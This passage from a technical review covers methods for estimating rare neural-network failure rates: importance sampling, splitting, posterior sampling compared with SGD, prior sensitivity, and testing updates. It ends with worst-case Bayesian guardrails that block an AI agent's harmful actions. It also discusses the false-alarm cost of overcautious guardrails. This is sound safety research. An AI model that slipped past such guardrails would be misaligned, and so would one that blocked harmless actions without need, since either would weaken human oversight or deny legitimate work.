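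In a separate comparison based on squared errors in the logarithm of the rate, importance sampling with MCMC was typically wrong by a factor of about 5 on the four-layer model, and a constant guess by a factor of 14. The factor of 5 understates the method's error in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's raw estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates, which a real user would not have. Parulekar and Liu object to this adjustment. Before the adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no failing input.

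Parulekar and Liu's own method applies splitting to the activations instead of the text. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations just before the output and use the target token's lead over the next-best token as the score. Each stage moves the activations with a gradient-based form of MCMC and rejects any move that takes the score below the current threshold. Since activations are continuous, small moves are possible again, and each move requires computing only the last step of the model.

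On the same benchmark, the splitting estimates were centred closer to the true rates than those from recombined activations, but their errors varied more from token to token. The estimates from recombined activations tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting had lower squared error in the log rate on all three models. Recombined activations did better under a loss that penalises underestimates severely, because that loss penalises overestimates less.

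The splitting estimates apply to the fitted distribution of activations, not the real one. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to the fit in the tails, and found no sign that poor MCMC mixing was the main cause. The sampler may also reach activations that no text could produce. The reference rates are uncertain too, since a rate of one in a billion is estimated from only about four observed failures.

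Both of these papers use deterministic models and single-token failures. Parulekar and Liu also describe a 2026 paper by Rico Angell and colleagues on longer harmful answers. It estimates how often the model's random choices produce a harmful reply to a fixed question. The proposal distribution for importance sampling is the same model with its activations pushed towards unsafe behaviour, and a correction factor converts the results back to the original model. This needs far fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model the question, but it estimates the failure rate on only that question, not over $D$.

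### Estimates without sampling

The hash example suggests working out the failure rate from the structure of the network instead of searching for failing inputs. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates this with a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once. If the conditions are independent and each holds on one input in a million, the catastrophe has a probability of $10^{-18}$. About 3 million samples are enough to expect one occurrence of each condition, whereas seeing the catastrophe would take around $10^{18}$ samples.

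The Center conjectures that such reasoning can always do at least as well as sampling. Its matching sampling principle says, roughly, that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the list of its weights, that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output. If the algorithm gets as much computing time as $m$ runs of the network, its squared error should be no greater than that of $m$ random samples. To keep the explanation from just containing the answer, the full version requires accuracy on average over many related questions about the network. A further version requires that finding the explanation take at most a constant factor longer than training the network.

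Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that this can work for simple networks with random weights. Their algorithm takes the weights of a particular network and describes the distribution of activations at each layer by its cumulants. The first cumulants are the means and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. Starting from normally distributed inputs, the algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, up to some maximum order, and takes the mean at the output as its estimate.

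Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of width $n$ and fixed depth, the algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough, whereas sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithms beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. In estimates of tail probabilities, the advantage grew as the events became rarer.

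Networks drawn from a posterior have been shaped by data, and the evidence does not cover such networks. The Alignment Research Center does not expect cumulant propagation to work even for a two-layer network with a trained second layer, because the cumulants that the method drops may then be the largest. It reports substantial progress on a different method for that case, but not a full solution.

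Relying on explanations that may be incomplete is also risky. The Center considers an estimator whose explanation suggests an average output of 0, but which then finds an output of 1 on all 100 inputs it checks. With $n$-bit inputs, it should report an average of $100/2^n$, since nothing in its explanation connects those inputs to the rest. If an output of 1 means failure, a network that always fails would get an estimate near zero unless the explanation included the reason for the failures. A random sample of 100 inputs would reveal the problem.

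### Combining input methods with weight samples

Any of these methods for a fixed network can run inside a loop over posterior samples. The inner method estimates $r(w_s)$ for each sampled network $w_s$, and $\hat R$ is the average of these estimates. If the inner method is unbiased and the networks are fair draws from the posterior, $\hat R$ is also unbiased, even if each inner estimate is noisy.

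Suppose every network fails about once in a million inputs. Splitting with six levels, 1,000 inputs per level and 20 moves per copy takes about 101,000 runs of the network and gives a relative error of about 23%, if the samples at each level are nearly independent. Repeating this for 720 networks takes 73 million runs, and averaging the estimates reduces the error to about 1%. Direct testing would need about 13 billion runs for the same accuracy. Drawing 720 networks by HMC, as Izmailov and colleagues did, requires computing gradients on about 2 trillion images, so estimating the networks' failure rates by splitting would add almost no computation by comparison.

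The inner estimates have to be averaged as rates, not as logarithms, although plots and losses in this field usually use logarithms. For the earlier 99%/1% posterior, averaging the logarithms gives 1.1 in a million, about 90 times too low.

Better input methods would help little with that posterior. Overestimating the good networks' failure rates tenfold would raise $R$ by only 9%, and reporting them as zero would lower it by 1%. The bad networks account for almost all of $R$, and a better input method does not reduce the number of independent networks needed for a 10% error, which is about 9,700. Rare-input methods are most valuable when all the networks fail at similarly low rates.

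One could also apply splitting to the network and the input together. Each sample is then a pair $(w,x)$, the score measures how close network $w$ comes to failing on input $x$, and the target at threshold $L$ is

$$p(w \mid \text{data})\; p(x)\; \mathbf{1}[s(w,x) \geq L]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the score is at least $L$ and 0 otherwise. The product of the surviving shares estimates $R$ directly. Moves can alternate between the input, which costs one run of the network, and the weights, which requires a pass through the training data to check that the new network still fits. This would concentrate the effort on the networks that contribute most to $R$. But it cannot find dangerous networks in a mode that no chain can enter.

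## Whether the posterior describes the network in use

Even a perfect sampler would only measure how often networks drawn from the posterior fail, but the network people use comes from ordinary training. $R$ is informative about that network only if training produces the same kinds of networks as the posterior, in roughly the same proportions. Whether or not this holds, for some failures the share of failing networks in the posterior depends only on the prior and the architecture, not on the data.

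### Training compared with posterior sampling

Developers train most networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Its small random batches add noise to the weight updates, much as SGLD does deliberately. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) explains that SGD with a constant step size moves toward an optimum and then fluctuates around it. With the right settings, the spread of the weights approximates the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a condition for SGD to fully match Langevin sampling, which is that the noise has the same strength in every direction and never changes.

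Real batch noise is stronger in directions where the loss is steeper. Partly for this reason, Scherlis and Belrose think it "likely false" that real training samples from the posterior. SGLD adds the right kind of noise, but they point out that it would need unrealistically long runs to sample from the posterior. They find a weaker hypothesis more reasonable, that training reaches each low-loss region about as often as the region's volume under the prior implies but gets the proportions within each region wrong. If that held for small failing modes too, $R$ could still be roughly right for trained networks. They say that confirming or refuting any version of the hypothesis will take more research.

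Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two distributions by counting. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They did this a million times from random starts, each time until the network labelled all 10,000 training images correctly, and recorded its labels on 100 test images. They treated each pattern of 100 labels as one function, which makes about $10^{30}$ possible functions. For the posterior, they drew a million functions from a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that a Bayesian network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide.

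For the common functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average probability of a function was only about $10^{-30}$. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of both the trained networks and the posterior. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues also found good agreement for clothing images, film reviews and several variants of SGD. They conclude that the posterior is the main influence on which functions training finds, and that training settings have a smaller effect.

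That smaller effect can still matter. When they raised the batch size from 32 to 512 in one variant of SGD, the average test error rose from 1.13% to 2.67%. The posterior does not depend on batch size, so it cannot match both results. The agreement also broke down when they replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The average test error was then 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the posterior. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the trained networks.

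Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, object that approximations based on infinite width don't directly apply to practical networks. They describe two later tests on finite networks, which gave opposite results. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network labelled every training example correctly. These networks generalised worse than networks trained by SGD, but the method is so slow that Peleg and Hein could use at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues (2026) used far more data and a simulation technique from molecular physics to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their models, the most common test performance among low-loss networks was at least as good as SGD's.

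Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Their aim was to estimate $g(A,Q)$, the number of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. The Wang-Landau algorithm does this with a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and accepts a move to accuracies $(A',Q')$ with probability

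$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right\}$$

The walk starts with the same guess for every value of $g$ and raises the guess for a combination each time it visits it. This makes it less likely to return to common combinations, and the guesses settle once it visits all combinations about equally often. Pakman and colleagues found that SGD's advantage over random networks that fit the training data generally shrank as the training set grew. This is encouraging for using posteriors with large data sets, at least for typical accuracy.

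### What agreement on common functions leaves open

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can depend on networks that are too rare to affect any of these comparisons. In the digit experiment, 2.3% of the training runs ended in functions that did not appear among the million posterior draws. Missing these functions hardly changes the estimate of average accuracy, but it could badly distort the estimate of a rare failure rate. If these networks failed dangerously on 1 input in 100 and the other networks never did, the average failure rate over training runs would be 2.3 in 10,000, while an estimate from the posterior draws would be zero.

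A test set of 100 images is also too small to detect rare failures reliably. If a network fails on one input in 10,000, there is a 99% chance that none of the 100 images triggers a failure, so the network would usually count as the same function as a sound one. Mingard and colleagues note that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of networks needed for similar results, so going from 100 images to 200 would take about a trillion networks instead of a million. They could calculate posterior probabilities for functions with many errors, but could not measure how often SGD finds those functions.

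Pakman and colleagues counted only networks whose test accuracy fell within a range ten percentage points wide around the most common value. This saved computation, but it left out any networks that fitted the training data and did much worse on the test set.

A result about Gaussian processes suggests that disagreement might be greatest at intermediate distances from the data. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) uses SGD to draw approximate samples from a Gaussian process posterior. These samples match the true posterior close to the data, and very far away both return to the prior. The large errors are in between, where the model extrapolates. Neural networks may behave differently, but many worrying failures would involve inputs in this region.

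The direct way to learn how often training produces a bad network is to repeat the training. The computation used for the CIFAR-10 HMC run could have trained 120,000 ordinary networks. If training produces some dangerous kind of network once in 10,000 runs, about 12 of those networks would be of that kind. But nobody can afford to train a large language model thousands of times.

### Posterior odds and prior odds

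By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds between two networks are

$$\frac{p(w_1 \mid \text{data})}{p(w_2 \mid \text{data})} = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid w_1)}{p(\text{data} \mid w_2)} \times \frac{p(w_1)}{p(w_2)}$$

The likelihood depends only on a network's outputs for the training inputs. If the two networks give the same outputs on those inputs, the first ratio on the right is 1, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds. Mingard and colleagues point out that functions that label every training example correctly differ in posterior probability only because of the prior.

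The same argument works for groups. Let $A$ be a group of failing networks and $B$ a group of sound ones. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{\text{average likelihood in } A}{\text{average likelihood in } B}$$

where the averages weight networks by their prior probability. If the failures occur only on inputs unlike the training data and the two groups otherwise behave alike, the second ratio is 1. Adding more training data of the same kind does not change the odds, because it changes both likelihoods by the same factor.

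The prior odds need not be even, since the architecture affects how many weight settings produce each kind of behaviour. For example, Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimates suggest that the prior favoured their normal image classifier over the one trained to do badly on held-out images. But a prior that favours sound networks helps us estimate $R$ only if we can work out how strongly it favours them.

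For a concrete case, take a classifier for road signs, and suppose that a certain sticker never appears in the training photographs. One of the network's inputs, $m$, is 1 if the sticker is present and 0 if it is not. The network computes the score

$$s(x) = s_0(x) + v\,m$$

and answers "stop sign" if the score is above 0. Let $s_0$ be 4 for every stop sign, and let the prior for the weight $v$ be a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation 1, independent of the other weights. In training, $m$ is always 0, so $v$ never affects an output and its posterior is exactly its prior. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, prove this for any first-layer weight whose input is always zero in training, if its prior is independent of the other weights.

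A network misreads stop signs with the sticker if $v$ is below −4. The share of networks that misread these signs is therefore $\Phi(-4)$, or about 1 in 32,000, whether the training set has a thousand photographs or a billion. If one input in 1,000 is a stop sign with the sticker, this failure adds about 3 in 100 million to $R$, all of it from the 1 network in 32,000 that misreads every such sign.

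Photographs that include the sticker would lower the failing share. If the network's probability for "stop sign" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, one correctly labelled photograph of a stop sign with the sticker roughly halves the share, and ten cut it by a factor of about 1,800.

In ordinary training, the loss does not depend on $v$, so its gradient with respect to $v$ is zero and only weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, can change $v$. Weight decay shrinks $v$ towards zero, where the network ignores the sticker. Without weight decay, $v$ keeps its random starting value, and the failing share depends on how widely the developer spread the starting weights. A posterior estimate of $R$ would therefore include a failure that a network trained with enough weight decay does not have.

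In most real networks, the weights that respond to the sticker also respond to familiar shapes and colours, so the training data constrain them. The odds formula still holds, but it applies to whole networks, and the bell curve for one weight no longer gives the prior odds. In Kobialka and colleagues' network that multiplies its input by a slope, adding hidden units brings each weight's posterior variance closer to its prior variance, even when the slope is held at its best-fitting value. A weight can therefore look almost unaffected by the data although the data determine what the network does.

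### Prior scale, prior family and temperature

The table shows how the failing share in the sticker example changes with the modeller's assumptions. Changing these assumptions only for $v$ does not affect how well the network fits familiar signs.

| Assumption about $v$ | Share of networks that misread stop signs with the sticker |
|---|---|
| Gaussian prior, standard deviation 0.5 | less than 1 in $10^{15}$ |
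| Gaussian prior, standard deviation 1 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Gaussian prior, standard deviation 2 | 1 in 44 |
| Logistic prior, standard deviation 1 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Laplace prior, standard deviation 1 | 1 in 570 |
| Gaussian prior, standard deviation 1, posterior temperature 0.5 | 1 in 130 million |

The logistic and Laplace distributions have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so they give more probability to extreme weights.

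Average scores are much less sensitive to the prior. Izmailov and colleagues varied the scale of a Gaussian prior for both the CIFAR-10 and the film review networks, using one short HMC chain of 40 samples per setting. A very narrow prior hurt performance, but a wide range of scales worked well, all better than ordinary training. For the film reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.9% with a logistic prior and 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians. By contrast, in the sticker example, replacing the Gaussian with a logistic prior of the same standard deviation multiplies the failing share by 22.

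They suggest that the scores are insensitive to scale because averaging many overconfident networks can still give well-calibrated predictions, even though a wide prior may make nearly every individual network overconfident. If so, two priors can give averaged predictions that score equally well while their individual networks behave quite differently. $R$ depends on the individual networks, so it could differ between the two priors even if the scores don't.

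Sommer and Rügamer defend the standard Gaussian prior, partly because networks that use it have achieved excellent results and partly because ordinary training also works well from independent random starting weights. These reasons support using the prior for prediction, but they give little evidence about whether its tails are right for a weight like $v$.

Posterior temperature has been more controversial. Parallel tempering uses temperatures above 1 to flatten the posterior, whereas a temperature $T$ below 1 sharpens it into a "cold" posterior. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues argued that Bayesian networks need cold posteriors, because their networks predicted worse with the ordinary posterior ($T = 1$) than a single network trained by SGD did. This worried many researchers, since Bayes' rule gives no reason to prefer any temperature other than 1 if the model is right.

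Izmailov and colleagues disagreed after testing temperatures between 0.03 and 10 on the film reviews. They got the best accuracy and likelihood at $T = 1$, although slightly colder posteriors were better calibrated. They traced most of the earlier effect to data augmentation (random crops and flips), which they had not used in their own runs. When they ran Wenzel's code without augmentation, the advantage of cold posteriors disappeared. Augmentation in effect gives the network more data than is counted in the likelihood formula, so some sharpening may be reasonable. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) report that later work attributes much of the effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood for classification, not to a flaw in the posterior.

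This dispute is also about average scores, and settling it would not determine the right temperature for rare failures. Tempering the whole posterior raises both the prior and the likelihood to the power $1/T$. For a weight the data don't constrain, this multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{T}$, so a temperature of 0.5 reduces the failing share from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 130 million. If the modeller sharpened only the likelihood, to allow for augmented data, $v$ would keep its prior and the share would stay at 1 in 32,000. Random crops and flips of photographs without the sticker provide no information about $v$, so 1 in 32,000 seems the more sensible answer.

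### Corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five intensities. The table gives accuracy on the original test images and average accuracy over all the corruptions.

| Method | Original images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
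| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical steps and preconditioner | 87.5% | 73.4% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| HMC, one chain | 89.6% | 70.9% |

HMC went from the best accuracy to the worst. At high intensities, a single ordinary network was more accurate than even the average of all 720 HMC samples. On the strongest version of one corruption, which makes the image coarser, HMC was 44% accurate and the single network was 69% accurate.

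Individual HMC networks can do even worse than their averaged predictions. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits with heavy noise, a single HMC network was right about 20% of the time and an ordinary network nearly 60%. The posterior-averaged failure rate on these inputs is therefore about 80%, roughly twice that of the network a developer would deploy. Izmailov and colleagues point out that posterior samples fit the training data less closely than trained networks do. Averaging their predictions more than makes up for this on clean images, but not on noisy ones.

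Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the mechanism in the sticker example. The corner pixels of the digit images are always black, so their weights have no effect in training and each HMC network has random values for them. When noise brightens the corners, these random weights disturb the rest of the network. Ordinary training with weight decay drives these weights towards zero, so the trained network largely ignores the corners.

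The same can happen without black pixels if some fixed combination of the inputs, $c \cdot x$, is zero for every training image. Adding any multiple of $c$ to a hidden unit's incoming weights then doesn't change its response to any training image. Under a Gaussian prior with the same width in every direction, the weights stay as spread out along $c$ as they were before training. If $c \cdot x$ is not zero for a corrupted image, the unit's input shifts by a different random amount in each network.

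Small effects from many inputs add up. If the sticker covers 16 pixels, each with its own free weight of standard deviation 1, the weights' sum has a standard deviation of 4, and the failing share rises from 1 in 32,000 to about 16%. A corruption that changes the whole image can involve far more free weights.

The problem also occurs with changes other than noise. On the digit images, a small convolutional network with a Laplace prior did no better than random guessing when the images were brightened or covered with artificial fog, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. When Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested digit classifiers on photographs of house numbers, the convolutional Bayesian networks were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones. But on a second collection of natural photographs, CIFAR-10 networks sampled by HMC beat a single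 ordinary network, but not an ensemble.

Lower temperatures help only with some kinds of change to the images. In the experiment with noisy digits, HMC at a temperature of 0.001 did about as well as ordinary training. This fits the explanation above, since that temperature shrinks the spread of free weights to about a thirtieth of its usual size. But across all the digit corruptions, a temperature of 0.01 did not significantly improve results on average, and it worsened them for brightened and striped images.

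Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues improved accuracy on changed inputs by using a prior that gives the first-layer weights low variance in directions that the training images do not use. They could not have learned from the training data that this prior was better, because weights in those directions don't affect the fit. They needed either tests on changed images or a judgement beforehand that networks should ignore anything absent from their training data. The more recent results that Sommer and Rügamer collect in support of sampling include no tests on corrupted images.

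### Sampling only a language model's adapter

Large language models are too big for anyone to sample all their weights at present, but sampling a small part is feasible. A common way to fine-tune a model is to add an adapter, a relatively small set of new weights, and train only those. Write $a$ for the adapter weights and $b_0$ for the fixed weights of the original model. Sampling the adapter then estimates

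$$R(b_0) = \int r(a, b_0)\; p(a \mid \text{data}, b_0)\; da$$

which is the average failure rate over different fine-tunings of one original model. It leaves out all uncertainty about the original weights.

Suppose one pretraining run in a hundred would produce a model with a hidden fault that makes it fail on one input in a hundred. The other runs produce models that never fail, and fine-tuning never removes the fault. The average failure rate over all models is then 1 in 10,000, while the average over adapters is 1 in 100 if the original model has the fault and zero if it does not. The adapter average is more relevant to a developer who has already chosen the original model, because its weights $b_0$ are known. But a thousand sampled adapters all share those weights, so they give only one chance to draw a faulty original model. If the fault has a very rare trigger, all thousand networks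 may have it and still pass the same tests.

The prior-odds problem also remains. Fine-tuning data usually cover a narrow range of tasks, and the adapter's effect on other inputs may depend largely on its prior. An adapter can therefore fit the fine-tuning data just as well and still damage behaviour the original model learned in pretraining.

The evidence on partial sampling is thin. In the Llama 3 experiment that Sommer and Rügamer cite, the model scored 0.80 at recognising unfamiliar text with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.95 with sampling, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The loss on English text was slightly worse with sampling, at 4.40 instead of 4.20, and neither score measures rare failures.

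## Choosing which failure figure to report

After a developer has sampled networks and measured how often each one fails, someone has to choose a figure to act on. It could be the average $R$, an upper quantile of $r(w)$ (such as the failure rate that 99% of the posterior does not exceed), or, most cautiously, the failure rate of the worst network that is still plausible given the data. For the earlier 99%/1% posterior, in which most networks fail once in a million inputs and a few once in a hundred, these figures range from one in a million to one in a hundred.

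### Averages, quantiles and worst cases

The average failure rate $R$ suits a company that keeps retraining and cares about the total number of failures. Suppose it deploys 1,000 networks, each a fresh draw from the 99%/1% posterior, and each handles a million inputs. The expected total is a billion times $R$, or about 101,000 failures. About ten bad networks cause 100,000 of these, and the other 990 cause about 990. Because the number of bad networks varies by chance, the actual total typically differs from the expected total by about 30%, but $R$ is still a sensible basis for planning.

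A regulator approving one network does not benefit from this averaging. A quantile is more useful because it shows what share of networks fail no more often than a stated rate. It also takes far fewer draws than the 9,700 needed to measure $R$ to within 10%. Among 299 independent networks there is a 95% chance of at least one from the worst 1%, so the highest failure rate in the sample is an upper bound on the 99% quantile at 95% confidence. But a quantile does not measure how bad the networks above it are. The 98% quantile here is one in a million and the 99.5% quantile is one in a hundred, so reporting several levels is safer.

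Some actions must not go wrong even once, and for these a low average or 99% quantile is little comfort. The worst plausible failure rate is meant for such cases, but it depends heavily on what counts as plausible. In the 99%/1% posterior, it is one in a hundred if a group with 1% of the probability counts, and one in a million if it does not. Using the worst network in a sample doesn't settle what counts as plausible, because its failure rate tends to rise as the sample grows. If the logarithms of the failure rates are normally distributed, and one standard deviation changes the rate by a factor of 7.4, the worst of a million networks will typically fail about 30 times as often as the worst of 720. A single weight setting in a continuous posterior has probability zero, so the user has to group networks by behaviour and choose the minimum probability a group needs to count as plausible.

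### Updating on tests of the network in use

Anyone approving one particular network can also test it. If a network fails with probability $r$ on each input, the probability of a particular sequence of $n$ results with $k$ failures is $r^k(1-r)^{n-k}$. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use this likelihood to assess autonomous vehicles. If the network passes all $n$ tests, the update weights each sampled network by $(1-r(w))^n$, and the new average failure rate is

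$$R_n = \frac{\sum_s r(w_s)\,(1-r(w_s))^n}{\sum_s (1-r(w_s))^n}$$

For the 99%/1% posterior this gives:

| Tests passed, none failed | Probability that the network is a bad one | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 100 | 0.37% | 1 in 26,000 |
| 300 | 0.05% | 1 in 168,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004% | 1 in 996,000 |

A bad network has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing all 1,000 tests, while a good one passes them all 99.9% of the time. So 1,000 passes lower the average failure rate from about 1 in 10,000 to about one in a million. If the network instead failed its first test, the probability that it is bad would rise from 1% to 99%.

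The tests alone could not support a figure of one in a million, since the zero-failure bound for 1,000 passes is only 0.3%. The rest of the evidence comes from the sampled networks, so the result depends on treating the network in use as a draw from the posterior. In this example, the result changes little if training produces bad networks more often than the posterior implies. Even if half of all training runs ended in a bad network, the average failure rate after 1,000 passes would be about 1.4 in a million.

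How often the bad networks fail matters more. If the 1% failed once in 1,000 inputs instead of once in 100, they would have a 37% chance of passing, and the average would be 4.7 in a million. That is roughly the worst case, because $r(1-r)^n$ is largest when $r$ is about $1/n$, where it equals about $1/(en)$, with $e \approx 2.72$. A group with a small share $s$ of the posterior can therefore add at most about $s/(en)$ to the average after $n$ passes. The same limit applies to networks that the sampler missed. After 720 clean draws, they could still add up to 0.42% to $R$ under the zero-failure bound, but once the network in use has passed 10,000 tests, they can add only about 1.5 in 10 million.

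All of this assumes that the test inputs come independently from the same distribution as the inputs in use. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain that tests of software that monitors a self-driving car therefore have to come from one stable set of conditions, such as dry urban roads by day, within one band of speeds and with one version of the software. They concede that a car's successive decisions are often related, so independence is at best an approximation. Passing the tests provides no evidence about failures on inputs that the testers never draw.

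Salako and Muhammad also show that test logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims if they don't distinguish a monitor's false alarms from its missed hazards, even when assessors try to use the logs cautiously. To tell the two apart, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the car needed to brake.

### When the prior is only partly known

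Zhao and colleagues warn that when tests produce few or no failures, conclusions depend heavily on the prior distribution of the failure rate. They prefer conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the few probabilities they can defend, then uses the prior that is worst for the claim among those consistent with these probabilities.

The extra caution can require about ten times as many tests. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider the claim that a program has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands without failure. Under a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, supporting the claim requires 4,602 tests without a failure. If the assessor specifies only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, the worst case consistent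 with them requires 46,861. They also cite an earlier result that, when a test fails and the fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier passes in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start counting again.

The worst prior depends on the claim being assessed. Suppose an assessor trusts that 99% of networks fail once in a million inputs but knows nothing about the other 1%, and the network in use passes 1,000 tests. For the average failure rate, the worst case is that the unknown networks fail about once in 1,000 inputs. For the claim that the network fails at most once in 100,000 inputs, the worst case is that the unknown networks fail slightly more often than that. Such networks would pass 1,000 tests about 99% of the time, so the assessor's confidence in the claim would stay at about 99.0%. The tests are therefore almost worthless as evidence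 for this claim, although they are strong evidence about the average failure rate.

### Bounds from the worst plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply worst-case reasoning to individual actions by an AI. They consider a set of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action causes harm. To explain why an average may not be enough, they imagine a committee whose members all have equally credible theories. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The other members can pull the committee's average below the correct estimate, but the highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct one.

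Real theories are not equally credible, so Bengio and colleagues need a rule for which ones to include. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one that has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory and $P(\tau^*)$ its prior probability. If $\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

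$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*, \text{data}) \;\leq\; \max_{\tau \text{ kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, \text{data})$$

for every proposed action $x$ and at every time as data accumulate. The proof works by showing that the true theory is unlikely ever to drop off the list. Misleading data can lower its posterior probability, but the inverse of that probability does not increase on average. It follows that the chance of the posterior ever falling below $\delta$ times the prior is at most $\delta$.

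The data do not have to be independent, but the true theory must be on a countable list and have a prior probability above zero. If its prior is 1 in 1,000 and the user wants 99% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 1 in 100,000, so a theory with a posterior probability of 1 in 100,000 can block an action. In practice, nobody knows the true theory's prior. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) uses the same kind of cut-off for a system that imitates a demonstrator. It recommends setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the prior probability of the demonstrator's true policy, and the programmers would have to estimate that probability.

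If the observations are independent draws from one distribution and the theories are all distinct, Bengio and colleagues give a simpler bound. They take the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability. Given enough data, the harm probability under that theory is at least as high as the true harm probability, but the theorem does not give the amount of data needed.

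Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, extend the idea to an agent that plans ahead. The agent keeps its most probable models of the world until they cover a share $\beta$ of the posterior, and then follows the plan with the best worst-case reward among them. It can also hand a decision to a trusted mentor, which it always does if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. For an event $E$ that has never happened, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

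$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

Here $w_E$ is the prior probability of a model that matches reality until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, this model predicts the observations exactly as well as the true one, so the data cannot rule it out. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep it on the list, any plan that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero.

The main attraction is that the designers don't have to list the disasters they want to avoid. But the set of models must contain the true model and the version with the disaster, and the mentor must not cause the disaster either. If $w_E$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.99999999.

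### The cost in false alarms

Bengio and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and ends. A list of ten hidden zeros and ones determines the rewards, so there are 1,024 equally likely theories. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a set limit.

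When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the cautious guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward, even with a lenient limit. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 90% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below about 1 in 10,000. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the cautious rule did about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average. At high values, it let dangerous actions through. Its estimates were still at or above the true risk more often than the theory guarantees, but mostly for fairly safe actions. For actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, it usually underestimated the risk.

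A guardrail given the true theory also allowed explosions in many games when the limit was 10% per action. A game lasts up to 25 actions, and if each has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 93%. A user who cannot accept even one failure therefore has to set the limit for the whole series of actions, whichever estimate the guardrail uses.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. However much data there is, some simple theory may fit it and still give a harmless action a high probability of harm, and they have no bound on how much this would hamper the agent. In Cohen and Hutter's design, being cautious means the agent spends time asking its mentor. They prove that these requests become rarer and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, but they can't say how soon, and the method is only practical for very simple sets of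 models. The guardrail in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* would also reject questions whose premise has a probability near zero, because estimates that depend on such a premise are unreliable.

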